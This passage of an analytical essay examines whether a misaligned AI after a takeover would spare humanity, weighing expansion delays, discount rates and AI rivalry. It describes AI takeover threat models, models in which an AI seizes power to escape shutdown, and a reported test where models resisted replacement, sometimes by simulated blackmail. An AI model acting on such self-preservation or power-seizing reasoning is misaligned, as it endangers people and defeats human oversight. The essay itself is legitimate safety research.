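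The same reasoning shows how much a single tonne adds. If the AI begins with a trillion tonnes of equipment, one more tonne brings every later stage forward by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² years, or 45 microseconds. Galaxies are slipping out of reach at a rate of thousands of stars a second, so the extra tonne gains the AI a fraction of a star. That is still an enormous gain in absolute terms for a tonne of steel. But the gain is now fixed, so it no longer doubles when someone extends the calculation by another year, and it is a negligible part of everything the AI will get.

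The biggest weakness in the case for a tiny D seems to be that a patient AI might doubt the limits themselves. Suppose it gives some probability p to physics allowing the economy to double every year for ever. In that world, a month's delay leaves it with 5.6% less on every future date. The expected loss is 0.056p, which exceeds the ordinary loss from a month's delay unless p is below about 3 in 10 billion. It's hard to see how even a superintelligence could be that sure about physics.

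If the AI cares about how much it has on each date, the remote possibility of endless growth could dominate its decision. If it cares about what it eventually achieves, it loses nothing from a month's delay in a world of endless growth, because it still reaches every level a month later. Physical limits on speed, energy and matter are among the best-supported claims in science, so p should be very small. But the estimate of 10⁻¹¹ for D assumes that those limits hold.

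### Would burning the biosphere help?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI could speed itself up by burning the biosphere. He bases this on a single figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The AI could use the extra energy to think faster, design better technology or speed up its intergalactic probes. Soares adds that he is quoting the figure from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years.

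Suppose the figure is right everywhere, including over deserts and open ocean, where there is much less to burn. The whole biosphere then holds ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so that comes to

2 × 10¹⁷ watts × 864,000 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ joules.

An AI that already collected all of the Earth's sunlight could get the same energy by waiting ten days. In that time, it would lose access to about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the reachable universe.

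The comparison looks better for Soares early in the expansion, because the AI collects far less than all the sunlight. At today's rate of energy use, 1.7 × 10²³ joules would last more than 250 years. But an early industry already has plenty of coal, which is easier to dig up and burn than a continent's worth of forest. Its growth depends mainly on how quickly the AI can build machines that turn fuel into work, and more fuel wouldn't speed that up.

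The biosphere is irrelevant as an energy source by the time the AI launches its probes, because the Sun puts out 1.7 × 10²³ joules in less than half a millisecond. If a little more energy would make the probes slightly faster, the AI could run its collectors for half a millisecond longer. Extra launch energy may not help, though, because each probe has to slow down at its destination with fuel it carries. Armstrong and Sandberg assume top speeds of 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light for probes that brake with fission, fusion and antimatter rockets, respectively. A 30-gram replicator needs a fusion rocket of about 15 tonnes to brake from 80% of light speed.

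Soares was explaining why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them, and for such an AI any gain is reason enough, however small. But ten days of sunlight would hardly ever be the deciding factor for an AI that cares about people slightly.

### Lives per second

The case for haste often rests on the enormous absolute size of the loss. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it contains 10¹³ stars. If a computer around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, then each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives, or 10²⁹ per second. If the humans are biological rather than simulated, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

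Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of never colonising space matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause lasts for years or decades. To someone who wants as many good lives as possible, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

*The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that even an AI with the goals we wanted might sacrifice everyone on Earth, because a delay of 0.1 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁹ seconds) loses about as many potential lives as there are people alive. One reader objected that an AI that reasoned this way would keep giving up what it had for something bigger later and never enjoy any of it. The author replied that the reachable universe is finite, so there is some final future to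 sacrifice for.

The arithmetic in the post is correct, but it changes w, the weight on people's needs, and doesn't make D any larger. An AI that values the people now alive only as 8 billion lives among all the possible ones gives them a w far smaller than any loss from delay in the table, so it wouldn't accept even a second's delay to save them. An AI that gives existing people a weight of their own, say a millionth of everything it could achieve, would accept a delay of thousands of years.

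Bostrom's point about risk can count for or against sparing people. A patient AI should be very reluctant to rush, since an extra one-in-5-billion risk to the whole project cancels out the benefit of starting a year earlier. But it should be just as reluctant to leave people alive if they pose a risk of that size. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares thinks they pose such a risk because humanity could build another superintelligence, and he expects that taking people apart would be easier than watching them for ever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion while using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is wrong, the danger from people would matter more to the AI than any delay they caused.

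### Speed matters more than the starting date

Stuart Armstrong has argued that anyone who wants to colonise the universe efficiently should take their time before launching and then travel very fast. A probe to a distant galaxy flies for billions of years, so extra speed keeps adding distance throughout the flight, while launching earlier adds only a small, fixed distance.

The exchange rate is easy to work out. If the AI can travel at a fraction F of the speed of light, it reaches a volume proportional to (F × R)³. Raising F by a small proportion s increases the volume by 3s, and waiting for a time t reduces it by 3t/R. The wait is worthwhile if

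t < s × R.

A 0.1% increase in speed is therefore worth waiting up to 16.7 million years for. Going from 80% to 99% of the speed of light nearly doubles the number of galaxies within reach, and going from 50% to 99% multiplies it by almost eight.

An AI might easily spend some years improving its probes before launching them. In that case, it could lose even less by accommodating people than the table suggests. If its industry would be ready a year before its designs, slowing the industry by six months wouldn't delay the launch.

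But research needs computers and experiments, and if sparing people slows those down too, the whole programme is delayed, research included. The AI may also have reason to settle nearby stars early, because it could use their resources to do more research. Neither point raises the loss above 3/R per year of delay, but both mean the AI can't assume the loss will be zero.

### How long would the delay be?

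Two researchers have guessed at the length of the delay. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable enough for people to survive would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year." He calls the question complicated because the answer depends on how the AI's growth unfolds. On the view he associates with Yudkowsky and Soares's institute but finds implausible, he thinks the delay would be hours or days.

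The other guess comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually have. This fits Ord's figures, by which a delay of about five and a half years would lose a billionth.

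The two guesses are about slightly different things. Greenblatt's month is the delay from keeping people alive, possibly in a shelter while the oceans boiled outside. He expects the AI would lose more by preserving the Earth itself, though probably still less than a billionth. If it kept people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds), it might lose a trillionth or less, which is about two days of delay.

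The support for these numbers is thin. Christiano gives his in a blog comment without a derivation, and Greenblatt warns that his notes are "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. They had little research to draw on. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineering studies of what an economy with abundant AI and robot labour could build, and Epoch can think of only one public example, Binder's work on energy. A study of how much an AI would lose by keeping the Earth habitable would also have to compare expansion with and without that restriction.

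By the formulas above, if industry doubles once a year, the AI can set aside at most 5.6% of its starting capacity without being delayed by more than a month. That might be enough to feed and house everyone if the economy had already grown several times over, but not at today's size. A month also leaves no room for a limit on waste heat, which added a delay of two and a half years in the example. So on Binder's slower estimates of growth, keeping the whole planet habitable would probably delay the AI by more than a month.

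A delay of only a month is easier to defend if growth is faster. Binder's cheapest solar panels could double in between ten days and a month. If the whole economy doubled every month, the AI could set aside half of its capacity and lose only a month. Moving five doublings into space, where each took six weeks instead of four, would delay it by about ten weeks. Faster growth would therefore give people less time to react, but the AI would also lose less time by sparing them. This is presumably why Christiano expects a delay of only hours or days if growth is extremely fast.

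For a patient AI without rivals, even a large error in these guesses matters little. If Christiano's estimate of a one-month delay were too low by a factor of 100, the delay would be about eight years, and the AI would lose 1.5 billionths of the reachable universe.

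## When would an AI be too impatient to wait?

A patient AI would lose only about 15 parts in a trillion from a month's delay, but an impatient AI could lose far more. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, argues that AIs will probably leave humanity alive but powerless. A commenter on the post suggested that if a superintelligence discounts the future at all, it might care more about finishing its immediate goals promptly than about the slight value it places on human survival.

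### Two ways to discount the future

An agent discounts the future if it gives an outcome less weight the later it comes. In exponential discounting, an outcome t years away has a weight of e^(−ρt), where the discount rate ρ is the same for short and long delays. At a rate of 1% a year, the weight halves every 69 years.

In hyperbolic discounting, the rate is high for short delays and falls for longer ones. Psychologists often use the formula

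V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth now and k sets how steep the discounting is. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), which compares Americans with Japanese, fits this formula to people's choices between sums such as $80 today and $85 in 157 days.

Suppose k is 1 per year. Then $150 in a year is worth $75 now, so the agent prefers $100 at once. If both payments move nine years further away, the $100 is worth $10 now and the $150 about $13.60, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. Once the nine years have passed, it prefers the $100 again. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference this way, because the extra nine years reduce the value of both payments in the same proportion.

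### What does a month cost?

If sparing people delays everything an AI will achieve by t years, exponential discounting multiplies the value of all of it by e^(−ρt). The AI therefore loses

D = 1 − e^(−ρt).

An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year loses about 8 parts in 10,000 of the future's value by waiting a month, which is more than 50 million times what a patient AI loses.

Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, thinks that a very slight concern for people would usually be enough to keep them alive. He makes an exception for an AI to which a month's delay costs much more than one part in a million. For small rates, the loss is roughly ρt, so his threshold corresponds to a yearly rate of

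ρ = 12 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵,

or 0.0012%. An AI at this threshold still gives half weight to something that happens 58,000 years from now. That is extraordinary patience by human standards, and any AI much less patient than this falls under Greenblatt's exception.

| Yearly discount rate | Time for the weight to halve | Loss from a month's delay | Loss from 2.5 years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012% (Greenblatt's threshold) | 58,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.003% |
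| 0.1% | 690 years | 0.008% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.4% | 12% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 1.7% | 39% |

If sparing people would delay an AI by a month, an AI that puts a weight of w on their needs will spare them at any discount rate below about 12w a year. Greenblatt counts a weight above a thousandth as a large motivation, and at exactly a thousandth the limit is about 1.2% a year. If keeping the Earth habitable took two and a half years instead of a month, the limit would fall to 0.04%.

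The loss also depends on how fast the economy grows. If industry grows at the rate g and the AI sets aside a share f of its starting capacity, putting the resulting delay into the formula for D gives

D = 1 − (1 − f)^(ρ/g).

Suppose people need a fifth of the AI's starting capacity and industry doubles every year, which makes the growth rate g 0.69. The AI loses 0.3% if its discount rate ρ is 1% a year and 1.6% if ρ is 5%. If ρ is as high as g, the AI loses the whole fifth.

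*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a rule for decisions in biology, economics and machine learning. An agent should wait while its reward grows faster than it discounts, and collect once the two rates are equal. If industry doubles every year, an AI that discounts at more than 69% a year has no reason to build more of it, at least if its progress toward its goal is proportional to the resources it uses. It would use the existing power stations and factories for its goal straight away. That could be worse for people than an expansion, because the AI would never build enough industry to end the scarcity.

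### The prize gets smaller too

Discounting also reduces how much the AI has to gain. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so even at Greenblatt's threshold, its stars are worth about a tenth of a trillionth of what they would be worth if the AI could have them now. At a discount rate of 1% a year, they are worth practically nothing.

A rough calculation shows how much is left. There are about four stars per thousand cubic light years in the Sun's neighbourhood. If probes leave at nearly the speed of light and the AI discounts each star by the time it takes to get there, all the stars together are worth

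8π × 0.004/ρ³

stars that it could have at once. At 1% a year this comes to about 100,000 stars, and nearly all of the value lies within 850 light years. At 5% it is about 800 stars. Above roughly 47%, all the other stars together are worth less to the AI than the Sun.

As the total value the AI can expect shrinks, Earth's share of it grows, but that share starts so small that its growth alone wouldn't endanger anybody. Even at a discount rate of 5% a year, the sunlight that falls on the Earth is worth less than a trillionth of the total. The danger to people comes mainly from what the AI would lose by waiting.

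Discounting the future can even help people, because it reduces the value an AI loses by delaying its expansion. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. The 8 billion people alive are then worth 8 million stars. The reader expected such an AI to slow its expansion for their sake. A patient AI with these values wouldn't, because it loses access to 8 million stars about every 15 minutes. But an AI that discounts at 1% a year would spare everyone, because it loses the equivalent of only about 80 stars from a month's delay.

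Discounting raises w when the AI has a concern of fixed size for the people now alive, because it shrinks the value of everything else the AI could achieve. This doesn't help if the AI cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, because it discounts that too. The thresholds above take w as given.

Under hyperbolic discounting, an AI that values all stars equally would still care mostly about outcomes billions of years away, almost regardless of the discount parameter k. This is because the weight of a distant outcome falls only in inverse proportion to the delay, while the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of it. An extra month is negligible on that timescale, so this AI would lose about as little by waiting as a patient one would. It could therefore be quite impatient about the next few years and still lose very little by sparing people.

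### Where could impatience come from?

Developers build discounting into some AI systems. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, each step of delay usually multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed fraction, γ. Tannira and Bettencourt note that developers mostly choose γ for computational convenience. If γ is 0.99, the weight halves after 69 steps, which could be a minute of a video game or more than two months of daily decisions. With daily steps, γ would have to be about 0.99999997 to match Greenblatt's threshold.

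The trained AI won't necessarily discount at the same rate. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns discounted reward, and an AI that wants something far in the future may still earn plenty of reward during training. But training could also produce an AI that cares only about its current episode, the single task or conversation for which it receives a score.

Hubinger and a co-author suggest in *Open Problems in Myopia* that AIs with no concern for the future might be a route to safety. If such an AI were imitating a human, it would never do its job badly now to make it easier later. For the same reason, it wouldn't put years of effort into an industry that becomes useful only after its episode has ended.

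A deadline can make an AI impatient even if it doesn't discount the future. Suppose an AI wants to own as many factories as possible in 20 years. If industry is still doubling every year at that point, a month's delay leaves it with 5.6% fewer. If the deadline were a million years away, growth would have reached physical limits long before then, and a month's delay would reduce the total by less than a millionth.

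Some goals concern only the Earth, such as covering as much of its land as possible with forest. An AI with this goal gains nothing from other galaxies, except perhaps as a means. Farms and pastures cover a third of the Earth's land, and expanding into space wouldn't make that a smaller share of what the AI values. Even if the AI were perfectly patient, land would remain scarce for its purposes.

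An AI might also fear that people will shut it down or replace it before it finishes its plan. Tannira and Bettencourt treat the risk of losing a reward while waiting as one of the main sources of discounting. If the chance of shutdown or replacement is 1% each year, a plan that takes t years has a probability of about e^(−0.01t) of being completed, which is the same weight a 1% discount rate would give it. A yearly risk of 0.0012% is therefore enough to reach Greenblatt's threshold, provided that sparing people prolongs the risk.

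However, this kind of impatience can end. An AI that faces a 1% risk each year for 30 years has a 74% chance of surviving them. If its probes are then beyond anyone's reach, the distant galaxies are worth as much to it as before. In this case, the AI loses a lot by delaying, but the total at stake hardly shrinks, so a fixed amount of concern for living people makes up no larger a share of it.

The AI may not know how big the risk is. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over many possible risks produces a hyperbolic discount curve, because an agent that has survived for a long time was probably never in much danger. In their simplest case, an average risk of 5% a year acts like a 5% discount rate at first, 2.5% after 20 years and less than 1% after a century. The AI would therefore be most impatient early in the expansion, when resources are also scarcest.

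### What have tests of current models measured?

Language models show time preferences when researchers offer them choices. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It repeated each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repeats, and calculated the interest rate that best explained each model's answers. The rates ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving the user one of 36 names barely changed the results.

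If these figures were the models' own discount rates for everything they might achieve, all 16 would exceed Greenblatt's threshold by a factor of at least 3,000. Other tests give very different figures. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave small Qwen models a standard set of 27 money questions and found k below 0.005 per day, against about 0.013 for people. Under the hyperbolic formula, a reward loses half its value at a delay of more than 200 days for these models and about 77 days for people. In the earlier *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted more steeply than people did.

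*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence about the shape of models' discount curves. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as the immediate $1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better in larger models.

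Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. If the same curve held over billions of years, such a model would be nearly as patient about other galaxies as an AI that doesn't discount at all. But that is an enormous extrapolation from five years of data. Their main analysis also excludes the models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

Models are often inconsistent about when they will wait for a larger reward. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested rewards of up to about $85, and most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't consistently become more willing to wait as the premium grew or the delay shortened. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient.

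They also told models that the money had to arrive by a deadline one to five years away, then offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. The smaller Qwen model chose the ten-year option about half the time, even though the money would arrive too late to be useful. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the payment that met the deadline at least 95% of the time.

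A model's time preference is also easy to change. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) used future-oriented prompts to get DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini to choose later rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern to the smaller Qwen model's internal activity, which raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold. In *EconEvals*, when the prompt specified an interest rate, the models followed it with at least 94% accuracy.

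These results are weak evidence about whether a later system would wait for people. Someone who doesn't discount at all should still take $100 today over $103 in a year if a bank pays 5%. The models' rates of 4 to 11% may therefore mainly reflect rough estimates of what money earns. The tests are also far too coarse to distinguish an AI that would wait for humanity from one that wouldn't. At Greenblatt's threshold, $100 today is worth the same as $100.0001 in a month, but *EconEvals* tested no difference smaller than ten cents.

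Newer models gave more coherent answers in *EconEvals*, and the leading models respected deadlines that small ones ignored. If this trend continues, whatever time preference a later system has will probably govern its decisions reliably, so random errors are less likely to outweigh a slight impatience.

### Would an impatient AI seize power at all?

Greenblatt responds to the worry about impatience by arguing that most forms of it make a takeover less likely. If taking over requires years, much of what an impatient AI wants will have lost its value to it by the time it succeeds. Such an AI would also be more inclined to accept a deal from humans.

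This is a good reply for an AI that discounts very steeply. At 50% a year, a five-year takeover reduces the value to the AI by 92%. But at 1% a year the reduction is only 5%, and at Greenblatt's threshold it is 0.006%. So at a wide range of discount rates, an AI might be too impatient to wait a month for people but patient enough to spend years gaining power over them. An AI wouldn't need any patience if people handed it control of the economy.

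A deal with an impatient AI would have to pay quickly. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs for help such as revealing that they are misaligned. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check, perhaps much later, whether the AI had kept to the deal. The post says this suits AIs without high discount rates. A fixed sum paid in 20 years is worth 37% of its face value to an AI that discounts at 5% a year and almost nothing to one that discounts at 50%. Investment returns would make up for the wait only if they at least matched the AI's discount rate. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon, which would suit impatient AIs better.

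Developers might be able to satisfy an AI quickly using few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mainly wants a high score on its current task. Developers could give it one whenever they don't catch it undermining them. Suppose this gives the AI 99% of what it could hope for, and it is 90% sure that they'll keep their word. It should then attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 89%. According to the post, this approach fails if the AI also has ambitious goals, distrusts the developers or becomes very confident that a takeover would succeed.

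The case for deals is weaker when an AI is impatient because it fears losing power. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, has a simple model of this. An AI earns a reward r at every step and discounts each further step by γ. As long as people are in control, they shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead seize power at a one-time cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. If it cooperates, it can expect

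r/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

and if it seizes power,

γr/(1 − γ) − C.

Cooperation combines γ and p into a single factor, γ(1 − p), so fear of shutdown and plain impatience have the same effect until the AI considers taking over. For example, an AI with γ = 0.9801 and no risk of shutdown has the same combined factor, 0.9801, as one with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk at each step. Both expect about 50r from cooperating. The first would get only 49r − C from seizing power, so it never does. The second would get 99r − C, because seizing power removes the risk that made it impatient, so it seizes power whenever C is less than about 49r.

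Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize power always succeeds. If failure left the second AI with nothing, it would need at least a 51% chance of success, even if trying had no other downside. In the model, an AI also gains no extra resources by winning. If it did, the first AI might have a reason to seize power too, but a weaker one than the second AI's.

People could offer the second AI more protection from shutdown instead of money. If they cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperation becomes worth 91r, and the AI does better by seizing power only if it loses less than 8r in doing so. The offer works only if the AI believes it. *Making deals with early schemers* describes credibility as the main obstacle to deals, since people may struggle to bind themselves to their promises.

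Fear of replacement makes weak AIs more open to deals. According to the post, an early misaligned AI with less than a 1% chance of gaining control should expect more capable successors to replace it, perhaps with different goals, so helping people may be its best option. A stronger AI with the same fear might do better by acting against people before it is replaced. Tests have shown signs of such behaviour. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models fictional company emails revealing that another AI would replace them. In many cases the models acted against the company, sometimes by simulated blackmail.

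A successful takeover would remove much of the AI's fear. If people were the only threat, the AI could then be patient, and it would give up very little by sparing them. But it might not feel safe yet. Greenblatt notes that an AI without total dominance could improve its odds of keeping power by killing most people. It would be killing them because they were dangerous, and it might do so even if it had plenty of land and energy.

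## What changes when several AIs compete?

A lone AI loses almost nothing by waiting, because nearly everything it leaves untouched this year will still be there next year. If it has rivals, they may take those resources first. Christiano therefore treats conflict as the main exception to his view that sparing people would take few resources, and he thinks it is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Expanding a few days faster would gain the AIs practically nothing as a group in the long run, but one AI that gets a few days ahead of the others could end up with a much larger share. An AI at war might also have to seize what people own, or grow without regard for the climate, to avoid losing.

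### Two equal rivals

Suppose two AIs of equal size both double their capacity every τ years. They claim sunlight, metals and other unowned resources in proportion to their capacity until nothing is left, and each keeps what it has claimed. If one of them starts d years late, its capacity is always smaller than the other's by the factor

r = 2^(−d/τ),

and its final share is r/(1 + r).

If industry doubles once a year, an AI that starts a month late gets 48.6% instead of 50%. If industry doubles every month, it gets a third. In the first case, the AI loses 2.9% of what it would otherwise have had, which is nearly two billion times what a patient AI without rivals loses from the same delay. The AI without rivals reaches each stage a month late but still gets almost everything, whereas the late AI with a rival loses the difference because the rival already owns it.

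A delay of a few days matters much less, unless growth is extremely fast. If industry doubles every year, an AI that starts two days late still gets 49.9%. If industry doubled every ten days, that AI would get 46.5%. So Christiano's point about a few days holds only if growth is about that fast or if small leads count for a lot in the contest.

An AI that sets aside a fraction f of its starting capacity for people has 1 − f times its rival's capacity at every later date. Its final share is (1 − f)/(2 − f), and the fraction it loses is

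D = f/(2 − f).

The doubling time no longer matters. Fast growth reduced what an AI without rivals lost by sparing people, because it shortened the delay, but it doesn't help against a rival that grows just as fast. Having many equal rivals instead of one makes things somewhat worse, because D rises from about half of f to nearly all of it.

Even this may understate the loss from starting late, because conflicts don't always end in a proportional split. Economists who model contests often raise each side's strength to some power m, so that a side with r times its opponent's strength can expect a fraction r^m/(1 + r^m) of the prize. With m = 1, this is the split above. As m rises, a small lead wins a larger share, until the stronger side takes everything and an AI that starts a month late gets nothing.

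| Starting capacity set aside for people | Loss without rivals (parts per trillion) | Expected share against an equal rival, m = 1 | Expected share against an equal rival, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 49.7% | 47.5% |
| 5.6% (a month's delay at yearly doubling) | 15 | 48.6% | 36% |
| 20% | 58 | 44.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 180 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows what m would be. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That would suggest a high m. The 30 years presumably come from how long an ordinary economy takes to double. But an AI with twice as many factories of the same design doesn't have 30 years of extra inventions, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage.

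The table also assumes that people's needs stay fixed. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries that start at equal size. One reinvests all its output, and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. If both kept this up for ten years, it would produce more than fifty times as much. An AI that gave people half of a growing output would therefore soon stop being a serious competitor. One that fed and housed them on a fixed budget would fall behind early on and then roughly keep pace.

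### Racing for the galaxies

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) looks at a later stage of competition, in which two groups from the same civilisation try to claim as much of the universe as they can. Sandberg assumes that both have reached the limits of technology and can turn matter entirely into energy, and that nothing travels faster than light. He also assumes that neither can profitably conquer what the other has claimed, because the owner could destroy it first.

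Each group turns a fraction a of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The probes then reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − a²),

where c is the speed of light. A group that makes half of its resources into probes can launch them at 86.6% of light speed. Now suppose that its rival has 1% less and wants to send equally many probes of the same mass. The rival has to put 50.5% of its resources into them, so they travel at 86.3%. If we ignore the expansion of space, they reach a galaxy a billion light years away almost 4 million years after the richer group's probes. The same thing happens at every other destination, so the poorer group gets none of them.

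This makes the two-rival model much harsher. An AI that sets aside 1% of its capacity at the start finishes expanding through the solar system with 49.7% of the resources, while its rival has 50.3%. On Sandberg's assumptions, it could lose every distant galaxy because of that difference. It would keep its part of the solar system, which is far more than people need, but D would be close to 1.

Sandberg gives several reasons why the richer group might not win everything. His result requires each group to know what the other is doing. The poorer group could send fewer but faster probes to a few valuable places and get there first, unless the richer group found out and did the same. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can go. If both groups can reach that limit, extra resources don't make the richer group's probes any faster, and luck partly determines which group wins a particular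 galaxy.

Sandberg concludes that the weaker of two competing groups may want to launch its probes early and in secret. Even a tiny gain in speed makes up for a long wait, as it does for a lone AI, so both groups have reason to keep improving their probes until their technology is mature. But the richer group would then win, and the weaker group can foresee this.

The weaker group could also gather nearby resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would take 361 years if it left at once, but it can get there in 214 years if it first collects resources from the surrounding stars. Collecting for less than 7 years wouldn't be enough, and collecting for more than 40 would give its opponent too big a lead. Sandberg calls this a strategic mistake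 by the stronger group, which could have claimed the nearby stars itself. The worry for people is that competitors have a strong reason to secure whatever lies closest.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, expects competition to use up far more. He imagines colonists who hop from star to star over many generations and differ in what they value. Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. If some colonists could keep up with the frontier and still grow in number, descendants who moved slightly faster could overtake them. Eventually, only colonists moving at the fastest sustainable speed remain at the frontier, regardless of what the founders wanted. They put so many resources into speed that, on average, only one of the seeds they launch from a star survives to start a new colony.

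Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant galaxies, so selection has few generations to work on. He also finds that fuelling the expansion takes only a very small part of the resources within reach. Whether Sandberg is right matters greatly for the distant future but less for people on Earth, because the expansion starts there and selection over thousands of hops would come far too late to affect them.

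Hanson found that colonists with the preferences that selection favours don't launch until growth at home has slowed, though he could show this in only two cases. The first part of the race would then take place in the solar system, while people still needed its land and sunlight. An AI could postpone most of its other aims until the race was over, since a probe that carries instructions for later flies almost as fast as one without them, but keeping people alive is harder to postpone.

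### Holding back alone

Binder argues that restraint is unstable when several parties could build an automated economy. If one US state bans the robots, the factories will be built in a neighboring state. If the United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base, since in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Even if both gave it up, they would have to keep the robots out of every other country. Each of those countries could get very rich by accepting them, and Binder expects that at least one would.

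Binder is talking about giving up fast growth altogether, which is much more than sparing people would require. A country that stays out of the boom falls behind by another factor of two every year, whereas an AI that sets aside a fifth of its capacity for food and housing stays 20% smaller than its rival. His argument also assumes that more parties could always join in, but after an AI takeover there might be only a few, and they might be able to keep everyone else out.

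Waste heat is closer to the situation Binder describes, because an AI that wants to limit waste heat has to stop growing on Earth, and one AI can't protect the climate alone. Suppose two equal AIs have together reached the seventh doubling of today's energy use. One stops there for people's sake, while the other keeps doubling its energy use every year. If both had kept growing, they would have reached the heat of the tenth doubling, about 11°C of warming, in three years. The remaining AI takes about four years to reach it alone, so people gain about a year, and the AI that stopped gives up most of its share.

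An AI could shelter and feed people on territory it controls even if its rivals didn't care about them, although it would fall somewhat behind. But keeping the planet habitable would need everyone's cooperation.

### Starvation as a side effect

Competition between AIs could kill people without a war. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who intends it: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody.

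In that scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to regard them as friends. Some countries give them legal rights. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and overtake humans in almost every remaining job. They soon do most of the buying and producing, and they outnumber human voters. In more and more regions, farming pays less than covering the same land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines also increases. People protest, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of farming ending worldwide, most of the remaining humans have starved or died of other side effects.

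A rough calculation supports the part about farmland. One hectare of the cheap solar film described in Part 4 of Binder's series would supply about 400 kilowatts, or 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. Even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, that would sell for $35,000, while a hectare of wheat brings in less than $1,000 at today's prices. Most farms haven't been replaced by panels because there is plenty of other land and people will pay more for food if it gets scarce. An industry that had already covered the deserts would be a serious bidder for farmland.

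But by the same numbers, people wouldn't have to be very rich to outbid the panels for cropland. The world uses about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, so each person would need around $7,000 a year, plus ordinary farming costs. People who owned even a small part of the machine economy could probably afford that, but people with no income would starve even though the economy was growing enormously. Deaths in this scenario therefore depend as much on who owns the machines as on how much land there is.

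The scenario is less convincing about politics. Critch and Tsimerman's robots vote and hold office, and many of them have human friends. If most robots cared slightly about people, they could pass a law to protect farmland. A robot business that spared a farm on its own might lose money, but a law that applied to all of them wouldn't put any at a disadvantage. Everyone would starve only if the robots hardly cared about people or failed to act together.

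### Could rivals agree to spare people?

Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era." AIs in a race have a good reason to coordinate, because if two equal rivals both wait a month, their shares stay at 50% each and they lose only the 15 parts per trillion that a lone AI would lose by waiting that long.

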